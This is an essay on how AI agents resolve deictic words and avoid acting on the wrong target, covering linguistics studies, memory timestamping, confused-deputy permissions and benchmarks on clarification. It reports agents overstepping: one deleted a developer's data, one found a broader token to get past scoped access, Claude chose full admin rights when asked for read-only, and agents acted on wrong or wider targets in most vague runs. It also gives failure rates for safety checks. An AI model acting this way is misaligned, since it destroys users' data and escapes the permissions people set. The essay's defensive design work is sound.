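All the accounts depend on one developer's Reddit post, which the developer had deleted by the time TechRadar published *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* on 25 September. Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss. The agent reported the problem itself, telling the developer to stop and read because it had broken something, but the script had already finished. Antipov mentions no change by Anthropic or the developer. He adds that Claude Code has a sandbox, but that it doesn't work on Windows without WSL2, a layer for running Linux programs.

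### Why "this" is harder than "here"

In all four incidents, the agent could in principle have checked what its command would act on, because the state file, the volume's details, the connection string and the junctions were all on machines it could query. But an agent can't find out what the user is looking at by running a command on the server.

"Here" nearly always has a folder or a channel to refer to, whereas "this file" depends on something the user did, such as opening a tab, selecting a line or glancing at a second screen. If the user selects a few lines in an editor and the harness sends the file name and line numbers with the message, the agent has a good equivalent of pointing. If the user types the same words into a separate terminal window or dictates them into a phone, the agent receives the word "this" with no sign of which file the user means. It can still look for a file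 mentioned earlier in the conversation, but that treats "this" as anaphora (a reference to something already mentioned), and the agent will be wrong whenever the user has moved on to something new.

Even when a user has selected some text, it may be unclear how much "this" covers. If they highlight a line inside a function and write "delete this", they could mean the line, the function or the whole file. "Delete this function" is clear unless the line is inside a function nested in another.

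The user's selection can also change before the agent reads the message. Suppose the user has payments.yaml open and sends "fix this file" while the agent is busy with another task. When the agent gets to the message ten minutes later, she has a different file open. "This" should refer to payments.yaml, so the harness needs to save the selection with the message, as it would a timestamp. If it looks up the open tab only when the agent starts work, the agent will edit the wrong file without raising an error.

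"This environment" contains a demonstrative but usually works more like "here", meaning the environment the user is in. The agent has to find out which account and database the user is in, and whether its own tools are connected to the same ones.

Well before language models could use tools, researchers were building agents that could follow pointing. *Towards an Indexical Model of Situated Language Comprehension for Cognitive Agents* (Mohan, Mininger and Laird, 2016) describes Rosie, a robot arm that moved foam blocks around a table with four named locations, including a pantry and a stove. An instructor taught it words and tasks by typing in a chat window, and could point to an object by clicking on it in the camera feed.

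Rosie chose its candidates according to the kind of expression the instructor used:

- For "it", Rosie considered only objects involved in the current exchange.
- For "this" or "that cylinder", it considered the objects it was attending to. These were the objects in the current exchange together with those that someone had recently pointed at or that Rosie had recently used:

  *O*(attend) = *O*(exchange) ∪ *O*(recent)

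- For "the cylinder", it considered everything the camera could see.

Rosie then removed candidates that didn't fit the description, the stated position or the verb. "Open it", for example, could apply only to the pantry or the stove. If several objects remained, it preferred those in the current exchange, and if that still left more than one, it asked the instructor.

Mohan and colleagues tested this on 25 instructions while adding objects to the scene. Versions of Rosie that used the camera view, alone or with knowledge of the task, needed to ask more questions as the number of objects grew. Versions that also tracked attention asked the same number in every scene. Rosie eventually identified the right object every time, because it could keep asking. Stanford CoreNLP, a language-processing program that had only the text, got ten references (28.6%) wrong.

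The researchers wrote this small test themselves, and only seven of its references used words like "this" and "that". Current models understand text far better than CoreNLP did, but a model that receives only the text still can't tell where the instructor clicked.

Rosie's method would need some changes for a code editor. It gives priority to objects in the current exchange, so it would favour the file under discussion over a tab the user had just opened, which is wrong if she opened the tab to say "now fix this one". The method's way of limiting the candidates should transfer more easily. A project may contain thousands of files, but the user will have opened, selected or mentioned only a few of them in the last several minutes. If the harness passes that list to the agent, the agent can at least ask, "Do you mean payments.yaml or orders.yaml?"

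## Reading "I", "here" and "tomorrow" in other people's text

Agents read forwarded messages, chat logs and documents retrieved by search, and the deictic words in these texts depend on the writer's situation. An agent can ask its user which file "this" refers to, but it usually can't ask the author of an old email. Suppose a supplier emails Dana, "Can you send me the March invoices? I'm here until Thursday." Dana forwards the email to her agent and adds, "Please deal with this." In the supplier's lines, "you" refers to Dana, "me" refers to the supplier, and "here" probably means the supplier's office. An agent that read the whole email as Dana's words would send the invoices to Dana.

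### Direct and indirect speech

English can mark the boundary between two people's contexts with quotation marks. Suppose Maria, who is in Boston, describes a conversation that she had with Andrew in Atlanta. She could use either of these sentences:

- Andrew said that I was born here.
- Andrew said, "I was born here."

The first means that Maria was born in Boston, and the second that Andrew was born in Atlanta. In Kaplan's terms, the characters of "I" and "here" are the same in both sentences. Indirect speech applies them to Maria's context, *c*, and direct quotation applies them to Andrew's, *c′*:

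I(*c*) = Maria, here(*c*) = Boston

I(*c′*) = Andrew, here(*c′*) = Atlanta

Kaplan's rule that only quotation can shift what words like "I" and "here" refer to in English holds firmly for "I". The linguist Craige Roberts notes that English "I" and "you" never seem to change their interpretation inside a reported clause, whereas theorists have had to explain away shifted uses of "here" and "now" as a separate sense of those words.

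The rule is also weaker for "tomorrow". *Tomorrow isn't always a day away* (Anderson, 2019) gives the example of Jane saying two weeks ago that a package "would arrive tomorrow, but it never came". That makes sense only if "tomorrow" is the day after Jane spoke, even though the sentence doesn't put her words in quotation marks. To test whether people accept such sentences, Anderson asked them to rate captions for the last panel of comic strips from 1 to 7. In one strip, Kate promises to water Kevin's plants the next day and then doesn't.

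| Ending of "Kevin is angry because Kate said that she would water his plants ..." | Average rating |
|---|---|
| the correct weekday | 6.6 |
| "the next day" | 6.4 |
| "tomorrow" | 5.3 |
| the wrong weekday | 2.9 |

These averages come from 72 American English speakers, after Anderson excluded 50 who hadn't clearly separated the correct captions from the wrong ones. In a second experiment with different people, "tomorrow" averaged 5.6. Most participants accepted it, but a few rated it as low as the wrong weekday. When the caption had no verb such as "said", the average fell to 4.1 and participants were more sharply divided. An agent that reads "tomorrow" in an indirect report therefore has two possible dates, and may need the rest of the sentence ("but it never came") to choose between them.

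In some languages, even an unquoted "I" can refer to someone other than the speaker, which linguists call indexical shift. In Turkish, a sentence that translates word for word as "Burak thinks I graduated" can mean that Burak thinks he himself graduated, or that he thinks the speaker did. A second Turkish construction, which turns the verb into a noun, allows only the speaker reading, so the shift depends on the grammar of the clause. Anderson cites a similar case from Korean. If someone asks on 8 January, "Who did Mary say a week ago would leave tomorrow?", the Korean word for "tomorrow" can mean 2 January or 9 January. An English translation that replaces the word with a date can give only one of these, so an agent that stores only the translation may lose the other reading.

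### What models did with quoted and reported words

In *Un-considering Contextual Information*, Oğuz, Bakman and Yaldiz (2025) tested whether models follow the English rule when the story around a sentence suggests something else. GPT-4o wrote 100 sentences for each of "I", "you", "here" and "tomorrow", and the researchers checked a quarter of the items by hand. Each sentence appeared with and without quotation marks, and after each of two backgrounds, one that favoured the outer speaker's context and one that favoured the reported speaker's. A background that helped with the quoted version was therefore misleading for the unquoted one. This made 1,600 two-option multiple-choice questions.

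In one of them, Stephen describes his friend Adam, who usually gets the best marks in class and brags about it. Stephen then says, "Adam says that I will get good grades on the final exams." The background makes it likely that Adam was talking about himself, but "I" can only refer to Stephen.

The four models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, all from 2024. On average they interpreted unquoted "I" correctly 99% of the time. When "I" was inside quotation marks, GPT-4o and Gemini scored above 94% and Claude 89%, but DeepSeek fell to 17% when the background favoured the outer speaker.

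The models did much worse on "here". In a typical question, Lisa is sitting in a café in Denver and recalls a visit to Milwaukee with Deborah. She says that Deborah told her Jennifer "wanted to attend a conference here". By the rule, "here" is Denver. The models chose almost entirely by background, picking Milwaukee if the story said the friends hadn't been to many conferences there. The paper reports accuracies of over 96% when the background favours Milwaukee and under 2% when it favours Denver. These figures make sense as the share of answers that chose Milwaukee. They can't be accuracies, because Denver is the correct answer both times and a model that followed the background would do well only when it favoured Denver. Quotation marks helped, though scores still ranged from over 37% for GPT-4o to over 97% for DeepSeek.

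The paper's results for "tomorrow" may be reversed, because its sample questions swap the labels for the two readings. The paper reports that the models nearly always chose the outer speaker's context, even inside quotation marks. Claude and Gemini did so every time, GPT-4o 94% of the time and DeepSeek 83%. If the reported result is right, the models took a "tomorrow" quoted from last summer to mean the day after the present conversation. But the samples label the answer "will do it in the future" as the reading tied to last summer's conversation, although the day after that conversation is long past. If the scoring used the same labels, the models nearly always chose last summer's date, which is the correct reading of the quotations. The samples for "you" have the same reversal, so the results for "I" and "here" are safer to rely on.

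The earlier *Do LLMs Recognize me, When I is not me* (Oğuz, Ciftci and Bakman, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 156 questions about the Turkish "I". Half used the construction that allows "I" to shift, and half used the one that rules it out. GPT-4 was right on 88% of the first kind and 55% of the second, so it often shifted "I" where Turkish grammar doesn't allow it. Its average of 72% was slightly below the 75% it would have scored by always answering "the speaker". The background influenced its choices here too.

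There seems to be no published repeat of either study on models from 2025 or 2026, which are far more capable. *Structured yet Bounded Temporal Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the nearest later work, tested four models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, on how distant events seem from the present. All four judged events within about 50 years relative to a "now", but the experiment didn't involve anyone else's "now". It is unknown whether current models still interpret a colleague's "here" based on plausibility.

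### "The server goes down tomorrow"

Most text that an agent retrieves has no quotation marks around it. The harness typically searches a store of documents and pastes the matching passages into the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A passage from the middle of an email arrives without the header that gives the email's author and date.

Suppose Sam, an engineer in Los Angeles, posts "The server goes down tomorrow" in a team channel at 17:30 on Monday 30 November 2026. A colleague forwards the message on Wednesday. On Saturday 5 December, a user asks an agent whether any outages are coming up, and the agent's search finds Sam's message. There are at least four dates from which the agent could count:

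| Date used as the anchor | What "tomorrow" comes out as |
|---|---|
| the day Sam wrote it, in Los Angeles (30 November) | Tuesday 1 December |
| the same moment in UTC (1 December) | Wednesday 2 December |
| the day the colleague forwarded it (2 December) | Thursday 3 December |
| the day the agent reads it (5 December) | Sunday 6 December |

Only the first is what Sam meant. The last is the most harmful for this user, because it turns a past event into a warning about the next day. The second and third show why *a* date on the passage isn't enough. The store needs to record when the author wrote the words, including the author's time zone, and copying or forwarding a file must not overwrite that record.

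Each passage should also be labelled with its author ("I"), its recipients ("you"), and the channel, office or machine it refers to ("here" or "the server"). A forwarded email needs separate labels for each message it contains, so that the supplier's "me" isn't confused with Dana's.

Some memory systems for agents already do part of this. *Memory-R2* (2026) puts each speaker's memories in a separate block under that speaker's name. It also tells the model to work out phrases such as "last year" from the timestamp of the stored memory instead of the time of the question. *SAG-Mem-1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that shows the model complete messages with their speakers, dates and identifiers. That list doesn't include a place, so the model could work out the date of Sam's outage but might not be able to identify "the server".

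### From "tomorrow" to a date

Researchers call the conversion of a phrase such as "tomorrow" into a calendar date time normalization, and they were doing it with software long before language models. The usual notation is TimeML, a markup language for times, events and the relations between them. Piryani and colleagues trace it to TimeBank, a collection of annotated texts from 2003. Its tag for time expressions is TIMEX3. For Sam's message, the markup might be:

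```
The server goes down
<TIMEX3 tid="t1" type="DATE" value="2026-12-01" anchorTimeID="t0">tomorrow</TIMEX3>.
```

Here *t0* is the date of the message, which the file records separately. The reader can see the original word, the calculated value and the anchor used to calculate it.

HeidelTime is a well-known program that writes such tags using handwritten rules. A program of this kind first finds the time expressions in a text, then decides what type each one is, and finally calculates a value. For "tomorrow" the last step is simple:

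value("tomorrow") = date(*t0*) + 1 day

The calculation itself rarely fails. More often the program has the wrong anchor or has misjudged the phrase:

- **Wrong anchor.** News reports usually count from the publication date, but a story that mentions 3 May and then "the following day" is counting from 3 May. If Sam had written, 'On Friday the hosting company told me, "The server goes down tomorrow"', the quoted word would mean Saturday 28 November, and a rule that looked only at the message's date would still give 1 December.
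- **Wrong direction.** "Friday" can mean the one before or the one after, and the tense of the verb may be the only clue.
- **Wrong span.** A program that finds "next week" in "the end of next week" gets too long a period.
- **Vague phrases.** "Recently" has no exact date, so any exact value is invented.

Phrases that depend on other events are even harder to interpret. *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a reader can't interpret "two weeks after" without first finding the event it counts from. The same work cites an experiment in which researchers replaced the dates in biographies with relative expressions. People and most models were then worse at putting the events in order.

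A language model can help find the right event or speaker, while ordinary code does the arithmetic. *Reliable Extraction of Clinical Follow-Up Instructions* (2026) divides the work this way for doctors' notes. Its neural network finds a phrase such as "within five weeks" and links it to the right instruction, and fixed code counts from the date of the visit. If a date is wrong, someone can check whether the network linked the wrong phrase or the code misread it. This division is sensible for agents too, provided the code counts from the date when the author wrote the text.

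### Converting when storing or when reading

A system can replace "tomorrow" with a date when it saves Sam's message or when an agent later retrieves it. Converting at storage makes the date searchable and gives every later reader the same answer. *DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark for agents' long-term memory, requires the writer of a memory to convert "last Friday night" if the session date makes that reliable, allows "a while back" to stay, and forbids inventing a date.

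A mistake made at storage is hard to undo if the original words are gone. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) compared memory systems with a plain search of the original conversations. The memory systems answered some questions that the search missed but failed on others that it got right, partly because they had dropped information when rewriting the conversations. On one benchmark, a model that searched the raw conversations in two rounds answered 90% of questions correctly, while 11 systems that reorganised the conversations into memories scored between 63% and 84%. Those systems changed far more than dates, so the gap doesn't measure how much converting dates reduces accuracy.

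Rewriting can also remove clues about time that don't look like time expressions. In an example from *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts* (2026), a memory system kept a date but changed "working" to "works". This kind of change can remove the suggestion that an arrangement is temporary, as when "she is working in Leeds" becomes "she works in Leeds".

SAG-Mem converts relative dates just before the model reads them. For a message dated 12 May 2025, its code changes "yesterday" to "yesterday (2025/05/11)". The stored text and the search index stay the same, so developers can later correct a faulty rule without rebuilding the store. The rule for "next" with a weekday may need correcting for some users. It picks the nearest such day after the message, so "next Friday" in a message from Monday 30 November becomes 4 December, though many English speakers would mean the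 11th.

Keeping the word and adding the date in brackets seems best at either stage, because a reader can check one against the other. The harness can also add how the date relates to the present, as in "tomorrow (Tuesday 1 December 2026, four days ago)". In the health-check study by Su and colleagues, models stopped treating a past appointment as upcoming once the harness added that its date had passed.

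### Searching by date

The search first has to find the right message, and the user's question may itself contain deictic words. *A Question Answering Dataset for Temporal-Sensitive Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) presents ChronoQA, a Chinese dataset with many such questions. The researchers built it from about 300,000 news articles published between 2019 and 2024. Of its 5,176 questions, 3,176 refer to time implicitly, such as which Chinese player reached the Wimbledon mixed doubles final "in July of last year". Every question comes with a reference date, because without one it would be unclear which year "last year" means.

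The paper doesn't compare accuracy on implicit and explicit questions, so it can't tell us how much harder the implicit ones are. It does compare search methods, by the share of relevant passages that each found in its top five results:

| Search method | All questions | Questions that need several documents |
|---|---|---|
| plain search | 54.6% | 26.9% |
| search with a time filter | 49.0% | 15.5% |
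| question split into smaller ones | 61.9% | 45.2% |

The time filter did worse than no filter. Chen and colleagues don't analyse why, but one likely risk is that a filter discards a useful passage when it gets the date of the question or the document wrong. Another is that a message may be written on a different day from the event it mentions. If the user asks on 5 December what happened to the server on Tuesday, a filter for messages written on 1 December misses Sam's, which was written the day before.

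A memory store can keep both of the dates that matter for this message. *LEDGER* (2026) separates *valid time*, the period in which something was true, from *recording time*, when it was recorded in memory. LEDGER simplifies this by treating the two as the same, but they differ for any announcement about the future. Sam's message has a recording time of 30 November, and the outage has a valid time of 1 December if the plan went ahead.

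The agent has no confirmation that the plan went ahead. A good answer to the user on Saturday would be: "On Monday 30 November, Sam wrote that the server would go down on Tuesday 1 December. I haven't found a later message that confirms that it did, and I haven't found any outages planned from today onwards." The agent should also name the server if the channel's records identify it, because the user may be thinking of a different one.

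## Checking the target before acting, and when to ask

If the agent names the wrong server in its answer about Sam's outage, the user can correct it with another message. The user can't reverse a deletion that way, so the agent has to find its mistake before it deletes anything.

Suppose a developer has a hosting dashboard open and types "delete this volume, it's only old test data". For an action this hard to undo, the agent can go through six steps:

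1. Work out the referent. The harness sent the developer's selection with her message, and the selected volume has the ID vol-7f3a.
2. Look it up independently, by querying the hosting provider. A settings file that calls vol-7f3a a test volume may be where the mistake came from.
3. State the result by full name. In this case it is the volume orders-data (vol-7f3a), in the production environment of the project "shop", with 212 GB of data and a last write eight seconds ago.
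4. Compare that with the request. Old test data is unlikely to be in production, and something is still writing to this volume, so the agent stops and tells the developer.
5. If everything matches, pin the target by keeping its ID in place of "this volume".
6. Act on the pinned ID, without interpreting "this" again.

Researchers have tested parts of this procedure, but apparently not the whole sequence.

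The comparison in step 4 has to check more than whether the target exists. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who said "cancel my job". The agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. That job existed, but it might have belonged to somebody else, so the agent also needed to check the owner.

Step 6 matters because a command can reintroduce a context-dependent name. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files, includes a case in which an agent tried to delete a file named "~". The agent had identified the right file, but a shell interprets a bare ~ as the current user's home folder, so the command deleted that folder. If the agent had used a full path, such as /srv/shop/~, the shell would have treated the character as part of the name.

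### What the approver needs to see

A harness can also ask the developer to approve the action, but "Delete this volume?" will not catch a wrong referent, because she interprets "this" from her own context. If she is thinking of the test volume and the agent has found the production one, she says yes and the mismatch goes unnoticed. An ID alone is hardly better, because few people remember which volume is vol-7f3a.

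A useful request gives facts that would be different for the wrong target:

> Delete the volume orders-data (vol-7f3a) from the production environment of "shop"? It holds 212 GB, including 14 backups, and the last write was eight seconds ago.

The target's environment shows when the agent is in the wrong context. The target's contents and last write can reveal a mistake even when the labels are misleading, for example because somebody once put live data in a volume named "test". The harness should get these facts from the provider, not the model, because a model that believes it is in staging may well write "staging" in the request. Some services also make the user type the resource's name before a deletion, which forces the user to at least glance at it.

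### When the target changes after the check

A correct referent can still change before the action takes effect. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Browser agents are prone to it because they look at a page, spend several seconds choosing an action, and then apply it to whatever the page has become. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, describe the failure as a change in what the action refers to:

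Bind(*a*, *s*(check)) ≠ Bind(*a*, *s*(use))

Here *a* is the action, *s* is the state of the page at each time, and Bind gives the element or value that the action refers to in that state. They don't mention deixis, but Bind works much like Kaplan's character, since the same action can refer to different things in different contexts.

Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on five real websites and nine pages the researchers had built. While the agent was planning, the layout shifted, a value such as a price changed, or something such as a one-time code expired. All ten agents failed when a value changed or something expired. Seven also failed when the layout shifted. The other three, which select a page element by its identity instead of its position on the screen, did not.

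Pinning therefore fixed which object the agent acted on, but facts about that object could still change. An agent told to buy a ticket if it costs at most $600 can press the right button after the price has risen to $700. Similarly, vol-7f3a will still be the same volume ten minutes after the check, but a colleague may have started using it.

*Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) studied agents that control a whole desktop through screenshots and clicks. Both studies tested a defence that checks for changes just before each action and cancels the action if it finds any.

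| | Browser agents (Jiang and colleagues) | Desktop agents (Xu) |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between looking and acting | typically 5 to 15 seconds | 6.51 seconds on average, from 3.18 to 13.23 |
| What the defence compares | the page's structure, text and layout | the area around the click, the whole screen and the list of open windows |
| What it caught | the changes in all 14 cases | all 180 visible changes |
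| What it missed | nothing in the tests, but about 0.13 seconds remain unprotected | 44 of 45 invisible changes to a web page |
| Time added to each action | under 0.05 seconds | under 0.1 seconds |

The desktop figures are for Claude Opus 4.6, and Xu measured the gap on only ten tasks. The screen comparison stopped one invisible change, and it did so only because of an unrelated flicker in the browser. The two defences miss different changes, because a monitor inside a web page can't detect a window that another program opens over it. Xu suggests adding a check of the page to the screen comparison.

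Jiang and colleagues also tried adding a warning to the prompt to be careful about page updates. It made no measurable difference, presumably because the agent still couldn't see changes that happened after it last looked at the page.

A "caught" change means that the harness cancelled the action and alerted the user, so these results don't show whether the agent went on to finish its task. False alarms are also possible, because web pages often change for harmless reasons, such as a new advertisement. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor can cause unnecessary pauses. Xu had no false alarms in 30 ordinary trials, but the true rate could still be nearly 10%, which would be a nuisance in an agent that clicks hundreds of times a day.

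A stronger remedy is to make the check and the action a single operation. Websites rarely offer this, but many databases do:

```
BEGIN;
DO $$ BEGIN
  IF current_database() <> 'shop_staging' THEN
    RAISE EXCEPTION 'wrong database';
  END IF;
END $$;
DELETE FROM carts;
COMMIT;
```

If the connected database has any other name, the exception cancels the whole transaction and leaves the carts intact. This only works if the live database has a different name. Two separate psql commands would give weaker protection, because each opens its own connection and the second could go to a different database.

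Asking a person lengthens the gap between checking and acting. If the developer approves the deletion after lunch, an hour may have passed since the agent looked, so it should repeat the lookup before it deletes anything. Her approval should cover only vol-7f3a as the request described it.

### The confused deputy

In both studies, the user's instruction never changed, and an agent could reason correctly from what it had seen and still act on the wrong thing. Anyone who controls the context that determines what a word refers to can redirect an action without changing the instruction. The same applies to context that isn't on screen. Editing a project's settings file can change what "the database" refers to, and replacing a folder with a link can change what "here" covers. A team that reviews its agents' instructions therefore also needs to control who can change these files and folders.

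How much harm a redirected action can do depends on the agent's permissions. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an example from the timesharing company Tymshare. The company's compiler kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the operating system gave it permission to write there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler's permission let it overwrite the billing records.

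The compiler wrote to the exact file the user had named, so it hadn't misread the reference. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having permissions from two sources, the user who ran it and the company, and no way to specify which it was using for which file. GNU's *confused deputy* makes the general point that the problem can arise when designation and authorization are separate.

For most agents, the user's words designate the target, while a login that somebody set up earlier provides the authority to act on it. Jones, Severi and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* that agents which operate a computer's interface act with the user's full privileges, including access to payments and account settings. An agent that misinterprets "this" can therefore act on anything the user can.

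Hardy's remedy is the *capability*, a reference that both identifies a thing and gives permission to use it. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, but he could not pass one for the billing file because he had no right to write to it. Rajani, Garg and Rezk prove in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities and ordinary access control are fundamentally different.

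For an agent, the nearest common equivalent is a token that works only on the intended target. If the token covers only staging, an attempt to delete a production volume produces an error. However, a token that covers all of staging still lets the agent delete the wrong staging volume. This protection also fails if the agent can find a broader token elsewhere, as the PocketOS agent did in April.

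These tokens are less convenient because somebody has to issue each one, renew it, and widen its access when a task legitimately needs more, such as a copy of the production schema in staging. Anthropic describes a similar trade-off with sandboxes, which it calls safe but high-maintenance because each new capability needs configuring.

Many users choose convenience over permission checks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. Agents can make the same choice. In one case the company mentions, Claude was supposed to set up read-only access to billing but chose a role with full administrative control. An automated check detected the mismatch.

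### Acting, looking or asking

Going through all six steps before every action would make an agent unbearably slow. Whether to act at once, look something up or ask depends on the chance that the referent is wrong and the loss if it is. For each option, add the time it takes to the expected loss that remains:

expected cost = *c* + *p* × *L*

The agent should choose the option with the lowest *c* + *pL*, where *c* is the time and effort the lookup or question takes, *p* is the chance that the referent is still wrong afterwards, and *L* is the loss from acting on the wrong thing.

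The table shows this calculation for two actions, using invented numbers and measuring in minutes of people's time. Reformatting the wrong file takes one minute to undo. Reconstructing a wrongly deleted volume takes 100 hours (6,000 minutes). The agent starts with a 5% chance of having the wrong target. A lookup takes six seconds and reduces the chance to 0.5%. A question with the full name and details takes another two minutes and reduces it to 0.1%.

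| Option | Reformat a file | Delete a volume |
|---|---|---|
| act at once | 0.05 | 300 |
| look, then act | 0.105 | 30.1 |
| look, ask, then act | 2.1 | 8.1 |

The agent should reformat the file without checking, because a six-second lookup would take more time than it saves. Before deleting the volume, it should do a lookup and then ask. With these numbers, a lookup is worthwhile once a mistake would take more than about two minutes to repair, and a question is worthwhile once the repair would take more than about eight hours. Because lookups take so little time, an agent should do them far more often than it asks questions.

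A question is also pointless if every answer would lead to the same action. If the developer wants one of two empty test volumes deleted and doesn't care which, the agent doesn't need to ask.

The quantity *p* is hard to estimate because an agent that has taken the wrong context for the right one will usually have no doubt. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has the agent estimate it by rating how much the request leaves open, from 0 to 1, and ask for clarification if the rating reaches a set threshold. Under the rule above, the threshold should fall as the loss rises. If an answer would settle the matter, a two-minute question is worth asking when *p* is greater than 2 ⁄ *L*. That is never true for the file, but it is true for the volume whenever *p* is above 0.033%. Few agents could estimate a chance that small, so it is safer for the harness to require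 a lookup before every irreversible action, however confident the agent is.

### Do agents notice what is missing?

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a problem similar to misreading "this". The study used 69 routine operations tasks, such as deleting stale branches or rolling back a release, each with 32 wordings. The wordings varied in how clearly they stated the action (four levels), how precisely they named the target (four levels, down to phrases like "the old one"), and whether a mistake would stay contained or affect shared systems (two levels). The files, tools and correct action stayed the same across a task's wordings, and scripts compared the system before and after each run.

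Across five combinations of model and coding tool, agents affected the wrong object, went further than necessary, or both in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. These rates describe mostly vague requests, not everyday use, because only one wording in 32 was explicit in every respect. Agents acted on the wrong object mainly because the target was unclear. Under the expected-cost rule, an agent should check the target or ask more often when the possible loss is larger, but telling the agents that a mistake would affect shared systems barely reduced their willingness to act.

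In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) measured whether agents ask for information they lack. They took 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries, and removed or obscured three to five necessary details in each. The agent could question a simulated expert, who answered only if the question targeted one of the missing or obscured details. The table gives the share of tasks that each model completed in at least one of three attempts.

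| Model | Queries, all details given | Queries, had to ask | Software, all details given | Software, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The drop is so steep partly by design. The researchers kept only tasks that models almost never completed by guessing, and an agent had to fill every gap to pass. They therefore also scored the questions themselves:

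Ask-F1 = 2*PR* ⁄ (*P* + *R*)

*P* is the share of questions that were relevant, and *R* is the share of gaps that the agent resolved. An agent that asks 50 questions, four of them relevant, and resolves four of five gaps scores 14.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 57.5% on queries, but also the lowest of the four on software, 29.9%.

Looking also helped agents discover what to ask. On the query tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps when it could inspect the database, but 11% from the task description alone. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in older models. Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code first and then asked roughly four questions per task. By the researchers' measure, it learned almost as much as Qwen 3 Coder did from six.

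Their study also compared complete reports of software problems with shortened versions of them. When the prompt said only that the agent could ask if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 44% of the shortened reports and asked needlessly about 8% of the complete ones. When the prompt said that questions were critical to success, those rates fell to 18% and 3%. But Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any of the prompts, and Llama 3.1 70B, given the strongest prompt, asked needlessly about 93% of the complete reports.

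Newer models do much better when they are told to ask questions and get answers. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) based 100 tasks on real freelance software jobs and told agents to clarify the requirements with a simulated client before starting. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the tasks without asking, 49% after asking, and 75% when it had the full requirements from the start. GLM-5.3 Flash completed 5%, 39% and 71%. Of the requirements that the client had fully explained, agents later gave wrong answers about some, with rates from 2.8% to 6.4% across the nine models in the study.

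In these last three studies, the missing details were mostly about what to build, not what a word referred to, so the studies are only indirect evidence about deixis. They do suggest that agents should not have to rely on their own judgement about when to ask.

Researchers are trying to improve that judgement. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model with a reward based on Ask-F1, and it asked better questions and completed more tasks. *CLEAT* (2026) trains agents to consider how valuable an answer would be. Its agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague requests and judged correctly whether to ask in about 84% of cases overall. The second figure matters because an agent that always asked would score 100% on the first. *CONTRA* (2026) keeps only the questions whose answers would change what the agent does. With a limit of five questions, it had the best balance of necessary and needless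 questions of the methods compared, on all four coding agents tested.

### When people stop reading the questions

More questions may also make each one less useful, because people learn to approve without reading. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That could mean nearly all the commands are safe, so the company also ran an experiment. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

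Most testers approved the dangerous command even though they could read it, which counts against the advice to show full details. The testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects, and the company was promoting an automated replacement for these prompts, but the result is too large to dismiss.

The volume example optimistically assumed that the question would catch four-fifths of the errors left after the lookup. With these catch rates instead, the question helps little or not at all. If the developer catches only 13.6% of those errors, the time lost with a lookup and a question is 28 minutes, barely less than the 30.1 minutes with a lookup alone. If she catches 5%, it is 30.6 minutes, so the question is no longer worth asking. Asking "Delete this volume?" without a lookup would lose 261 minutes even if she caught 13.6%.

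So the objection is a reason to ask rarely rather than never. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests they read some requests. They may have been objecting to the design more than checking for danger, but plans come up less often than permission prompts and give users more to judge.

In the experiment, Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and the rate did not fall as sessions went on. The check is less reliable at judging what the user's words permit. In an earlier Anthropic test on 52 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions, it missed 17%. In most of the misses that the company examined, the check identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission, such as "clean up the PR" for a command that overwrites a branch's history.

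That version also couldn't distinguish a job ID the agent had looked up from one it had invented, because Anthropic hides tool output from the check to protect it against planted instructions. Anthropic has since started giving the check the repository's current state before a command that could discard unsaved work. The harness looks up that state, so the check doesn't have to rely on the agent's account of what it is about to delete.

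## Testing an agent for wrong-context errors

A team that adds these checks still has to find out whether its agent picks the right target, and ordinary task tests show this poorly. The person who writes the test usually runs it a few minutes later on the same machine, with the same folder and account open, so every anchor gives the same referent, as in the sales manager's trial run.

Many test tasks also give the agent nothing deictic to interpret. In a sample task from *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026), the agent has to book a meeting "on 2026-01-01 at 09:00" in the only calendar available, so it could pass even if it had today's date wrong.

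### Changing one coordinate

A better test gives the agent the same instruction in two contexts that differ in one detail, such as the clock, time zone, working directory, account or selected file. The target of the agent's action should change if the instruction depends on that detail and stay the same if it doesn't.

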